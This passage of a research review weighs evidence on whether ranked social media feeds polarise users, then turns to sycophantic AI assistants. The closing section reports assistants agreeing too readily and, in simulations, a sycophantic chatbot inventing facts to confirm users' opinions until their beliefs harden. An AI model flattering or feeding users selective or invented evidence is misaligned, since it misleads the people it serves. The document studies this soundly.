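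Contact with the other side does not always help either. In a 2018 Twitter experiment that Levy discusses, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid people to follow automated accounts that shared opposing views, and found that this could increase polarisation. Levy suggests that opposing opinion leaders may upset people more than opposing news outlets do, and that people who would normally avoid such posts may react worst when paid to read them. If so, a feed's effect on polarisation depends heavily on which opposing posts it shows.

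### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Hostile posts could fill a feed simply because users follow hostile people. To separate the effect of ranking from that of following, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. It copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Any difference between the two sets shows what the ranking added to people's own choice of whom to follow.

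| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards a political camp | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other camp | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own camp | +0.08 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 SD |

These outcomes rest on participants' own judgements, and partisans may see hostility where others don't. But the results were similar when the researchers asked a language model to judge the tweets. Across all topics, the ranked tweets also made readers slightly happier, so the ranking did not favour only unpleasant feelings.

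The evidence that engagement ranking gives people what they like is mixed. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranking than with a chronological feed. When asked, participants also slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Apparently many people respond to political posts that they would rather not see.

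Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's own. Almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets by the other camp and fewer attacks on the reader's own camp. Attacks on the other camp were about as common as in Twitter's timeline, so people seem to mind hostility mostly when their own side is the target. Readers felt no better about the other camp than they did with Twitter's ranking.

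This result counts against the idea that engagement ranking isolates people, because Twitter's ranking showed them more posts from the other side than they would have picked for themselves. But Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them chosen by engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil posts by opponents. With a larger selection, people might have chosen differently.

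Milli and colleagues asked people how each tweet made them feel about the two political camps at that moment, and those feelings may have faded within hours. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, although Twitter's ranking worsened feelings about the other camp among both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

### Two degrees on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues looked for an effect that outlasts the moment of reading. In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, they recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter) in a desktop browser. To qualify, people needed a feed in which at least 5 percent of posts were about politics or social issues. In total, 1,256 people completed the experiment.

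A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent the posts to a language model. As Piccardi and colleagues explain in their 2024 preprint, the model checked every political post for eight things:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
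- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep socially apart from the other side
- biased judgements of politically disputed facts

A post counted as hostile or antidemocratic if it expressed at least four of them. Before any intervention, about a third of the posts participants saw were political, and a third of those met this test, or roughly one in ten of all posts.

The researchers ran two experiments at the same time, each with a control group whose feeds stayed as X had ranked them. They observed participants for three days, then applied the treatments for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other, with 529 people, it moved such posts up, which raised exposure by 23 percent. The extra posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's own politics. Participants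 in the first experiment could still reach the demoted posts if they scrolled far enough. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship.

The day after the experiment ended, people shown fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did. People shown more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Both results are only just statistically significant. The data are compatible with a warming of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and a cooling of 0.17 to 4.79 degrees. The effects did not differ noticeably between Democrats and Republicans. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

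Oddly, a 91 percent cut and a 23 percent increase had effects of about the same size, though the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the similarity is meaningful. The smaller change may have had as large an effect because the added posts all came from the reader's own side, and so presumably attacked the other side, whereas the demoted posts included attacks by both sides.

Piccardi and colleagues equate the two effects with about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation, though the comparison doesn't show whether feeds caused that rise. They asked only about warmth towards the other party, so the gap between people's ratings of the two parties changed by the same amount only if ratings of their own party stayed the same. The weekend of discussion in Dallas raised these ratings far more, but X can re-rank posts for millions of people every day, far more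 than could attend such an event.

#### How long the effect lasts

Nobody knows how long the two-degree change in feelings about the other party lasts, because Piccardi and colleagues did not survey participants again after that first day. In short questions inside the feed, participants reported feeling about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points angrier when they saw more. The researchers detected no difference in emotions by the final survey, but the change in feelings about the other party lasted at least a little longer than the change in anger.

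A researcher quoted by the science journalist Simon Makin points out that the effects might fade or build up over time. If X adopted the new ranking permanently, whether the effect grows with continued use or people get used to it would matter more than whether it survives a return to the old feed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found only a small effect over six months, which gives some reason to doubt that small changes like this steadily build up. But it tested different rankings, so the comparison is rough.

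#### What it says about X's own ranking

The control groups saw X's ordinary feed, so the experiment shows that this feed left people a couple of degrees colder towards the other party than a feed with hardly any hostile posts would have. It does not show that X's ranking left them colder than no feed at all, or than a chronological feed, which would also show angry posts to people who follow angry accounts.

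Ranking contributes to this effect only if it adds hostile posts, and Milli and colleagues found that it did so on the same platform a year and a half earlier. Together, the two experiments make a decent case that engagement ranking makes people like the other party less by showing them more hostility. This case is better supported than the claim that feeds isolate people, because each step has support from a controlled comparison. But X may have changed its ranking between the two experiments, and the combined effect could be much smaller than two degrees if the ranking adds only a few hostile posts. The Meta experiments on Facebook and Instagram and a 2026 study in *Nature* on X tested ranking more directly by switching people between ranked and chronological feeds.

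Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This complicates the case, because ranking by engagement might then favour politics without favouring hostility. The finding may still be compatible with Milli and colleagues' results. In the cycle-lane example, the calm and hostile posts drew the same number of responses, and only the weights given to different types of response separated them. If hostile posts get more of the responses that a company weights most heavily, they will rank higher even when their total engagement is ordinary. This is a guess, and testing it would require the weights that X used at the time.

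The best evidence against personalised feeds comes from these two experiments, and both are about affective polarisation. But Sunstein, the earliest critic of such feeds, was mainly worried that people's opinions would become more extreme. Levy looked for a change in opinions and found none.

### Feeds that learn from the behaviour they cause

Pariser described personalised filters as "prediction engines" that keep refining a theory of who each user is. Suppose the user in the cycle-lane example replies to the hostile post. The software may now raise its estimate of a reply to similar posts from 0.05 to 0.08, and the next one will score 0.86 instead of 0.56. The user may have replied only because the ranking put the first post at the top, but the software treats the reply as a sign of what this person wants. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser complained that Facebook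 was already shaping people's view of the world using little besides their likes.

Feeds adjust to users' behaviour by design, but it is much less certain whether this leads users step by step towards something worse. Levy found that Facebook's software filtered out opposing outlets slightly more over time, as one would expect if it was responding to what people clicked. People offered opposing outlets also seemed to spend less time on Facebook, which would give a company that wants their attention a reason to show them fewer such posts. Both findings are suggestive, but the changes were small. Milli and colleagues cite research in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Many of these viewers may have been looking for such material already, rather than being led down "rabbit holes" by recommendations, as many people had suspected.

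Users' own behaviour can also create feedback loops. Users tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so even a chronological feed partly reflects past ranking. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one, so they may have underestimated the ranking's effect. And if angry posts do well, people who want an audience will learn to write them, an effect that experiments on a small share of users miss.

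Critics can therefore answer almost any disappointing result by saying that the real damage happens in loops that no experiment has measured. They may be right, but the same loops could also weaken an effect, for instance if users tire of angry posts and stop replying. Without an experiment on a whole community, we can't assume that the unmeasured part of the effect is large.

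## The case that personalised feeds are a small cause

Many social scientists think that personalised feeds contribute little to polarisation. They argue that most people see little politics in their feeds, that people with strong views mostly choose their own sources, and that Americans were growing more hostile to the other party before feeds existed. Someone can accept all of this and still agree with Milli and colleagues that Twitter's ranking amplified anger, because the dispute is about how much that amplification adds to polarisation.

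### Older people and other countries

If the internet were the main cause of rising polarisation, its heaviest users should have polarised fastest. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested this with American surveys from 1996 to 2016. According to Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017), over 75 percent of people aged 18 to 39 got information about the 2016 campaign online, compared with less than 40 percent of those aged 65 and over. Yet affective polarisation grew three times as fast in the older group, and seven of the eight measures of polarisation rose more among the old than the young.

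In an essay for Stanford's alumni magazine, Gentzkow concedes that this doesn't rule out social media as a cause. It may have polarised the young while something else polarised the old, or it may have changed the content of television, which older people then watch. The three economists argue in a brief for the Cato Institute that such indirect effects would have to be quite large for the internet to be the main cause. That seems right, but a smaller effect remains possible, and the figures cover internet use in general rather than ranked feeds.

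Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), combined 149 surveys from twelve rich countries over about four decades. In the United States, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party rose from 27.4 degrees in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. (Iyengar and colleagues report smaller gaps, presumably because Boxell and colleagues leave out people who named a party only when asked a second time.) The gap grew more slowly in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, and shrank in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and West Germany. For most of these countries, the trend is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. People in all of them also went online, so the internet alone is a poor explanation for the American rise.

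Polarisation rose faster in countries whose politicians moved further apart, but not in countries where more people took to reading news online. Twelve countries are too few to establish a cause, and politicians may be following their voters. But politicians seem to have moved first in one case that Boxell and colleagues mention, the realignment of the parties in the American South after the civil rights era, which happened decades before personalised feeds existed.

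The trends since 2000 fit this position less well. The American gap grew by 2.8 degrees a decade before 2000 and by 9.3 degrees a decade afterwards. Since 2000 the trend has been upward in ten of the twelve countries, though often only slightly. Older causes can explain why polarisation was rising, but they don't obviously explain why it sped up.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) also found that most of the causal research links internet or social media use to more polarisation. But besides reading a ranked feed, people on social media post, argue and follow politicians, and they could do all of that on a platform that showed every post in chronological order.

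### How much politics people see

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to analyse data that researchers usually lack on what all active adult Facebook users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4 percent of this content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 percent from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources without a clear leaning.

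These figures are based on the politics of each post's source, regardless of the post's content. A photo of a colleague's dog counted as like-minded if the colleague shared the user's politics. Only 6.9 percent of what the median user saw was about politics, and 6.7 percent was news.

About a fifth of Facebook users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the worst fears about echo chambers are wrong, but fewer than a third of users got at least a quarter of their content from the other side. Most people's feeds favour one side without excluding the other. Their Facebook friendships are politically lopsided too, so these figures don't show how much the ranking contributes.

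### Recommendations on YouTube

Researchers have studied this question most closely on YouTube, where critics feared that recommendations were leading viewers to extremist channels. Researchers who tracked real viewers could see what those viewers watched, but not what they would have watched without the recommendations. Others programmed bots to click on recommendations, but had no real viewer to compare the bots with.

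In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two methods. They picked 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many from people who watched far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched whatever the real person had watched next. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

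Over the next 60 videos, the bots that followed recommendations generally watched material that was less partisan than what the bot that copied the person watched. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, whom YouTube was steering towards the middle.

In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate's viewing habits. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar about 30 videos after the switch, whether the bot had previously watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few after 90.

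Hosseinmardi and colleagues can show that YouTube's software was not pushing the real viewers further by the time the bots copied them, but not how those viewers came to watch far-right channels. They had been using YouTube's recommendations too, and some may have discovered their favourite channels that way. The results also apply only to YouTube since 2019, when the company changed its software to recommend less "borderline" content.

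Other audits disagree about which way the recommendations lean. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, found that they lean left, while Megan Brown and colleagues found that they lean slightly right.

None of these audits tested whether recommendations changed anyone's opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that did, with 8,883 people using a website built to look like YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next one from four real YouTube videos, watching up to five in all. Some participants got slanted options, with three of the four videos taking the same side as the one they had just watched.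 The others got two videos from each side.

The slanted options changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose conservative ones 12 points more often. Opinions hardly moved, with two exceptions, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 to 1, conservatives with slanted options ended up 0.03 points further to the right than conservatives with balanced ones. Among moderates who had started with a conservative video, the difference was 0.05 points.

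In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues imitated a rabbit hole by showing some people a fixed series of increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage. This had no more effect than a series whose videos were all equally extreme. But moderates who saw conservative videos ended up more conservative than moderates who saw liberal ones, so the videos could persuade people and the experiment could detect it.

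The slanted recommendations were a weak treatment, though. An increase of 6 to 12 percentage points over five videos is less than one extra like-minded video per person, which would be unlikely to change many minds. Liu and colleagues point out that their sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, far longer than in most experiments on persuasion, but they agree they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

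### The Meta experiments of 2020

Nyhan and colleagues also ran a much longer experiment on Facebook itself. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, which included the presidential election, Facebook pushed all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feeds of a random half of participants. In total, 23,377 people took part and answered at least one survey after the election.

| Share of what participants saw | Ordinary feed | Fewer like-minded sources |
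|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources with no clear leaning | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

Participants with the altered feed saw about 92 posts a day from like-minded sources instead of 143. They partly made up for this by reacting to a larger share of those posts.

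None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably. These included affective polarisation, how extreme people's ideology was, and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out any effect of 0.12 SD or more.

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), part of the same project, replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. They report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content. Again, neither polarisation nor political attitudes changed detectably. Liu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that ranking accounts for some, but not most, of the like-minded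 content on Facebook.

Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, argues that these experiments show the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by changing the feed. That conclusion is reasonable for like-minded sources, but it may not extend to hostile posts, because the altered feed contained only slightly fewer uncivil ones. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile political posts by 91 percent and did find an effect. Posts from people on one's own side may matter less than posts expressing contempt for the other side.

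### When people see more of the other side

If feeds polarise people by hiding opposing views, showing people those views should make them less polarised. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly selected group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account shared 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side.

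Republicans who received the offer moved 0.12 points to the right on a seven-point scale, or about 0.11 SD, compared with those who did not. The estimate rises to 0.60 points for those who could answer every weekly question about the messages, but only 53 Republicans could. Democrats moved very slightly to the left, but that could easily be chance.

This is evidence against the idea that mixing up people's feeds would cure polarisation. It is also evidence against the idea that feeds are harmless, since one extra account changed people's opinions within a month. Bail and colleagues could not establish why. Republicans may have reacted against the arguments, against the prominent people making them, or just to seeing more politics.

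Later experiments have mostly not found such a backlash. Levy's participants became slightly less hostile to the other party when Facebook showed them opposing news outlets, and their opinions stayed the same. In the Meta experiment, Nyhan and colleagues increased the share of content from the other side by about a third, and attitudes did not change. Liu and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Muhammad Haroon and colleagues nudged more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news and detected no effect on attitudes. A backlash therefore seems possible but not typical. These results fit Levy's explanation that a backlash depends on who is speaking and on paying people to listen.

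### Objections to the Meta experiments

The results from Facebook and Instagram are the strongest evidence that feeds matter little, so critics have scrutinised them most. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta changed its ranking during the study period as part of emergency measures. If these changes made the ranked feed less harmful than usual, Guess and colleagues, who compared it with a chronological feed, may have underestimated the harm that the normal ranking does.

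Meta had agreed that it could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Those safeguards protect against a company burying bad results, but they don't stop it from changing its product partway through a study. The objection is weaker for Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because both groups kept a ranked feed and any emergency measures presumably affected both.

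Critics also object that the experiments lasted only three months and covered only one election. Nyhan and colleagues agree that opinions may be especially hard to shift during a bitter presidential campaign. But Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after about a week during another presidential campaign, so neither the length nor the timing can be the whole explanation.

A more fundamental objection is that most participants had already used these platforms for years. If a feed changes someone's opinions in their first few months and the change lasts, removing the feed later will have no effect, even though the feed caused the change. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for experiments on new users. They found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook, but everyone they compared had already used it. Nyhan also warns, in Dartmouth's *Researchers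 Examine 'Like-Minded Sources' on Social Media*, that platforms could contribute to extremism in other ways.

### Switching the ranking on

Testing this objection requires people who have not been using a ranked feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found some on X, where users can choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, about three quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one.

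This allowed the researchers to make two comparisons. Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed, which tests the effect of introducing ranking. Among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed, a test similar to Guess and colleagues' experiment.

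| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on | Effect of switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD* |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD* |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD* |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD* |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD* |
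| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD* | 0.00 SD* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Turning the ranking on moved opinions to the right, but turning it off did not move them back. For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who kept the chronological feed. The combined effect of 0.12 standard deviations is modest and somewhat uncertain, as the data are compatible with effects from 0.04 to 0.21.

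#### The accounts people followed

Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in X's ranked and chronological feeds. About half the posts were political, far more than on Facebook, so the argument that people see little politics in their feeds doesn't apply to X. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the ranked feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 percent of the chronological feed to 11.3 percent of the ranked one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5 percent to 27.3 percent.

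People who switched the ranking on began to follow some of the accounts it showed them, especially those of conservative activists. By the end, 11.7 percent of them followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed with the chronological feed. People who switched the ranking off did not noticeably change whom they followed.

This could explain why switching the ranking off has so little effect. Someone who finds an activist through the ranked feed and follows her will still see her posts if he returns to the chronological feed, because that feed shows him everyone he follows. To check this, the researchers looked at what participants' chronological feeds would contain after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher for people who had switched the ranking on than for people who had never switched.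 This check covers only a small part of the sample, the 599 participants who ran the extension at the end.

The same process may have occurred on Facebook and Instagram, where participants in the Meta experiments kept the friends and pages they had added over the years. It would also fit a 2018 experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, in which people who left Facebook became less polarised politically. They stopped seeing posts from all the accounts they followed, which a chronological feed would still have shown.

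Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently to the same posts. They were a minority who had deliberately switched away from the default, and they were somewhat better educated and used X more often. Adjusting for differences like these did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences in personality. An experiment that randomly assigned new users to a feed from their first day would settle whether this explanation is right.

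#### Whether this is polarisation

A shift to the right is not necessarily polarisation, because the partisan gap in opinions stays the same if everyone moves equally far, as in the lunchtime discussion about banning cars. Here, the effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the ranking widened the gap, but the sample was too small to be sure.

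The direction of a feed's partisan skew probably depends on the platform and its owner. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew in the videos that TikTok recommended to bots, while Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite skew on YouTube. A feed that favours one party can change opinions without putting anyone in a bubble. Both critics of feeds and researchers who conclude that feeds are harmless may miss this effect if they look only for bubbles.

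Gauthier and colleagues' result on affective polarisation supports the view that feeds are a small cause. They compared X's own ranking with no ranking, which Piccardi and colleagues did not do, and found no effect. This weakens the argument that ranking makes people dislike the other party by showing them more hostile posts. Each step of that argument may still be correct, but the extra hostility seems to have been too small, at least on X in 2023, to lastingly change how people felt about the other party.

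The same experiment's results on opinions make it harder to dismiss feeds. Most X users have the ranked feed because it is the default. In seven weeks, it shifted the opinions of users new to it about as much as a month of paid exposure to liberal accounts shifted those of Republicans in Bail and colleagues' study. The Meta experiments could not have detected a lasting effect of this kind, because their participants had already been using ranked feeds.

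## The case that agreeable assistants harden beliefs

X's ranked feed seems to have changed users' opinions by showing them posts from activists, whom some users then followed. An assistant writes its own replies and can agree with whatever the user has just typed, so many researchers suspect that assistants harden beliefs more directly than feeds do. They argue that the way companies train assistants rewards agreement, and that users mistake this agreement for evidence and become surer of what they already thought.

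There is good evidence that assistants agree too readily. It is harder to say whether their agreement changes political opinions, because most of the relevant experiments used chatbots that researchers had instructed to flatter people.

### How training rewards agreement

Once a language model can generate text, companies adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and the company trains the model to write answers with a high predicted rating. If people rate an answer slightly higher when it agrees with them, the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy, even if nobody asks for flattery.

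Suppose a user calls a planned tram line a waste of money and asks what the assistant thinks. In 100 comparisons, raters choose a reply that agrees with her over one that raises objections 55 times. Training pushes the model towards the reply with the higher predicted rating rather than reproducing the 55–45 split, so this weak preference can lead the assistant to agree with users far more than 55% of the time.

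Sharma and colleagues (2023) made this explanation well known with *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), Sharma and colleagues observed that models changed their answers when users disagreed. Batista and Griffiths think training on ratings is only one of several possible causes of sycophancy. A model may also treat a request for help with an idea as a request to confirm it, or just continue the conversation in the direction the user has set.

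The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 because it flattered users so much. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and that the company admitted relying too heavily on short-term user feedback. According to the same article, former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said developers also deliberately trained models to be sycophantic, after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality.

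OpenAI's admission supports the standard explanation. But the episode also suggests a limit on how obvious flattery can be, since it embarrassed the company. The flattery that remains in a commercial product is presumably the kind that users enjoy without noticing.

### How often assistants flatter

Estimates of sycophancy vary enormously, mostly because researchers count different things. Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three models medical and mathematical questions, then disputed the answers. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that they found sycophancy in 58 percent of cases. That figure includes cases where the model corrected a wrong answer after the objection, which is what a user would want. The models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7 percent of cases.

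*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses a cleaner test. The researchers asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a mistaken belief attached, such as "I think the answer is X". They counted a response as sycophantic only if the model answered correctly when asked plainly but gave the user's wrong answer when the belief was attached. This excludes questions the model gets wrong both times, which reflect ignorance rather than sycophancy.

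Such tests need a right answer, which conversations about politics or personal life often lack. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has tried to measure sycophancy in real conversations where people asked for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier with criteria such as willingness to push back and praise in proportion to merit. According to results quoted by Willison (2026), sycophancy appeared in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

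These are a company's figures for its own product, and they depend on what its classifier labels as flattery. The differences between topics are probably more reliable than the overall rate. They suggest that an assistant flatters most when nobody can easily check its answer. That is worrying for political conversations, although the quoted figures don't cover politics separately.

### When agreement passes for evidence

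Batista and Griffiths argue that an agreeable assistant could harden the beliefs of even a perfectly rational user if she doesn't know how it selects what it tells her.

They describe the user as a Bayesian, meaning someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Call a hypothesis *h*, what she knew at the start *d₀*, and the new example that the assistant gives her *d₁*. Her new belief is then

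p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

In words, her new confidence in a hypothesis is proportional to her old confidence multiplied by how likely the new example would be if the hypothesis were true. This rule leads her towards the truth if the example comes from the world, so that d₁ ~ p(d | true process), where "~" means "drawn from". A sycophantic assistant draws its example from the hypothesis she has just stated, *h\**, so that d₁ ~ p(d | h\*). She can't tell where the example came from, so she applies the same rule.

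Suppose 100 residents each think there is a 60 percent chance that a new cycle lane has helped local shops and a 40 percent chance that it has hurt them. If the lane helped, three in four shops gained customers. If it hurt, only one in four did. Each resident tells an assistant whether she thinks the lane helped or hurt. Batista and Griffiths assume that people state a hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it, so 60 residents say the lane helped and 40 say it hurt. The assistant then tells each resident about one shop, chosen to fit what she said.

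| What the resident said | Hears of a shop that gained | Hears of a shop that lost |
|---|---|---|
| The lane helped (60 people) | 45 | 15 |
| The lane hurt (40 people) | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 45 |
| Confidence afterwards that the lane helped | 82% | 33% |

Every resident has changed her mind to some extent, yet the average confidence is still exactly 60 percent. Batista and Griffiths prove that this always happens:

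E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The left side is the average belief after the chat, and the right side is the belief before it. The calculation doesn't include the true effect of the cycle lane, so the residents as a group cannot have learned anything about it.

If the chats continue in the same way, about 60 of the residents will eventually be almost certain that the lane helped and about 40 almost certain that it hurt, whatever its real effect. An honest assistant would have led all 100 towards the truth. The residents started with identical opinions and never spoke to each other, so an assistant could in principle push people's beliefs apart without any of the group processes that psychologists have studied.

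### Guessing a rule about numbers

To test this on real people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. People who guessed "increasing even numbers" would typically try something like 8-10-12, learn that it fitted, and feel vindicated. But the rule was "any increasing numbers", so their test could not have exposed the mistake.

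In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. An assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, ran the game and supplied the examples, with different instructions for different groups. The 557 participants started with 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100. They then saw two more examples, and after each one they guessed and rated their confidence again.

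| How the assistant picked its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| As it liked (default model) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The assistant misled people even though every example it showed obeyed the rule. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by 2" and then saw 8-10-12 had no reason to reconsider, whereas 2-8-14 would have refuted the guess. People using the ordinary model did about as badly as those using the model with instructions to confirm. A fifth group used an assistant with instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct, but none about which numbers to show. In that group, 11.8 percent found the rule, so there is no sign that a flattering tone caused the poor results.

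In the random group, 16.1 percent of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent of those who saw confirming examples. Perhaps the less able participants gave up when the puzzle became frustrating, which would make random examples look more helpful than they were. But this can't explain most of the difference in how many people found the rule. If 16 percent of the random group had left without an answer, and all of them would have failed, about 25 percent of the group would still have found the rule.

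More awkwardly, one of Batista and Griffiths's main predictions failed. They expected confirming examples to produce fewer discoveries than contradicting ones, but the difference between 8.4 and 14.1 percent could be due to chance. The fivefold difference between the default model and random examples comes from an exploratory comparison. The results on confidence are much firmer, and they matter more to whether agreeable assistants harden beliefs.

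Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that political beliefs might be harder to shift than beliefs about a rule for even numbers, because people hold them more firmly, or easier to reinforce, because companies train their models to avoid giving offence.

### How repeated agreement can lead to false certainty

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked how far a long conversation could move someone who begins with no opinion. They were thinking of people who become convinced of outlandish ideas after long chats, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. A group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. No one can tell from individual cases whether the flattery caused the delusion, so Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations in which they could vary the flattery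 and keep everything else the same.

Each round of a simulated conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. She voices each answer as often as her confidence in it would suggest, so at 50 percent she is equally likely to voice either.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent something.
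4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

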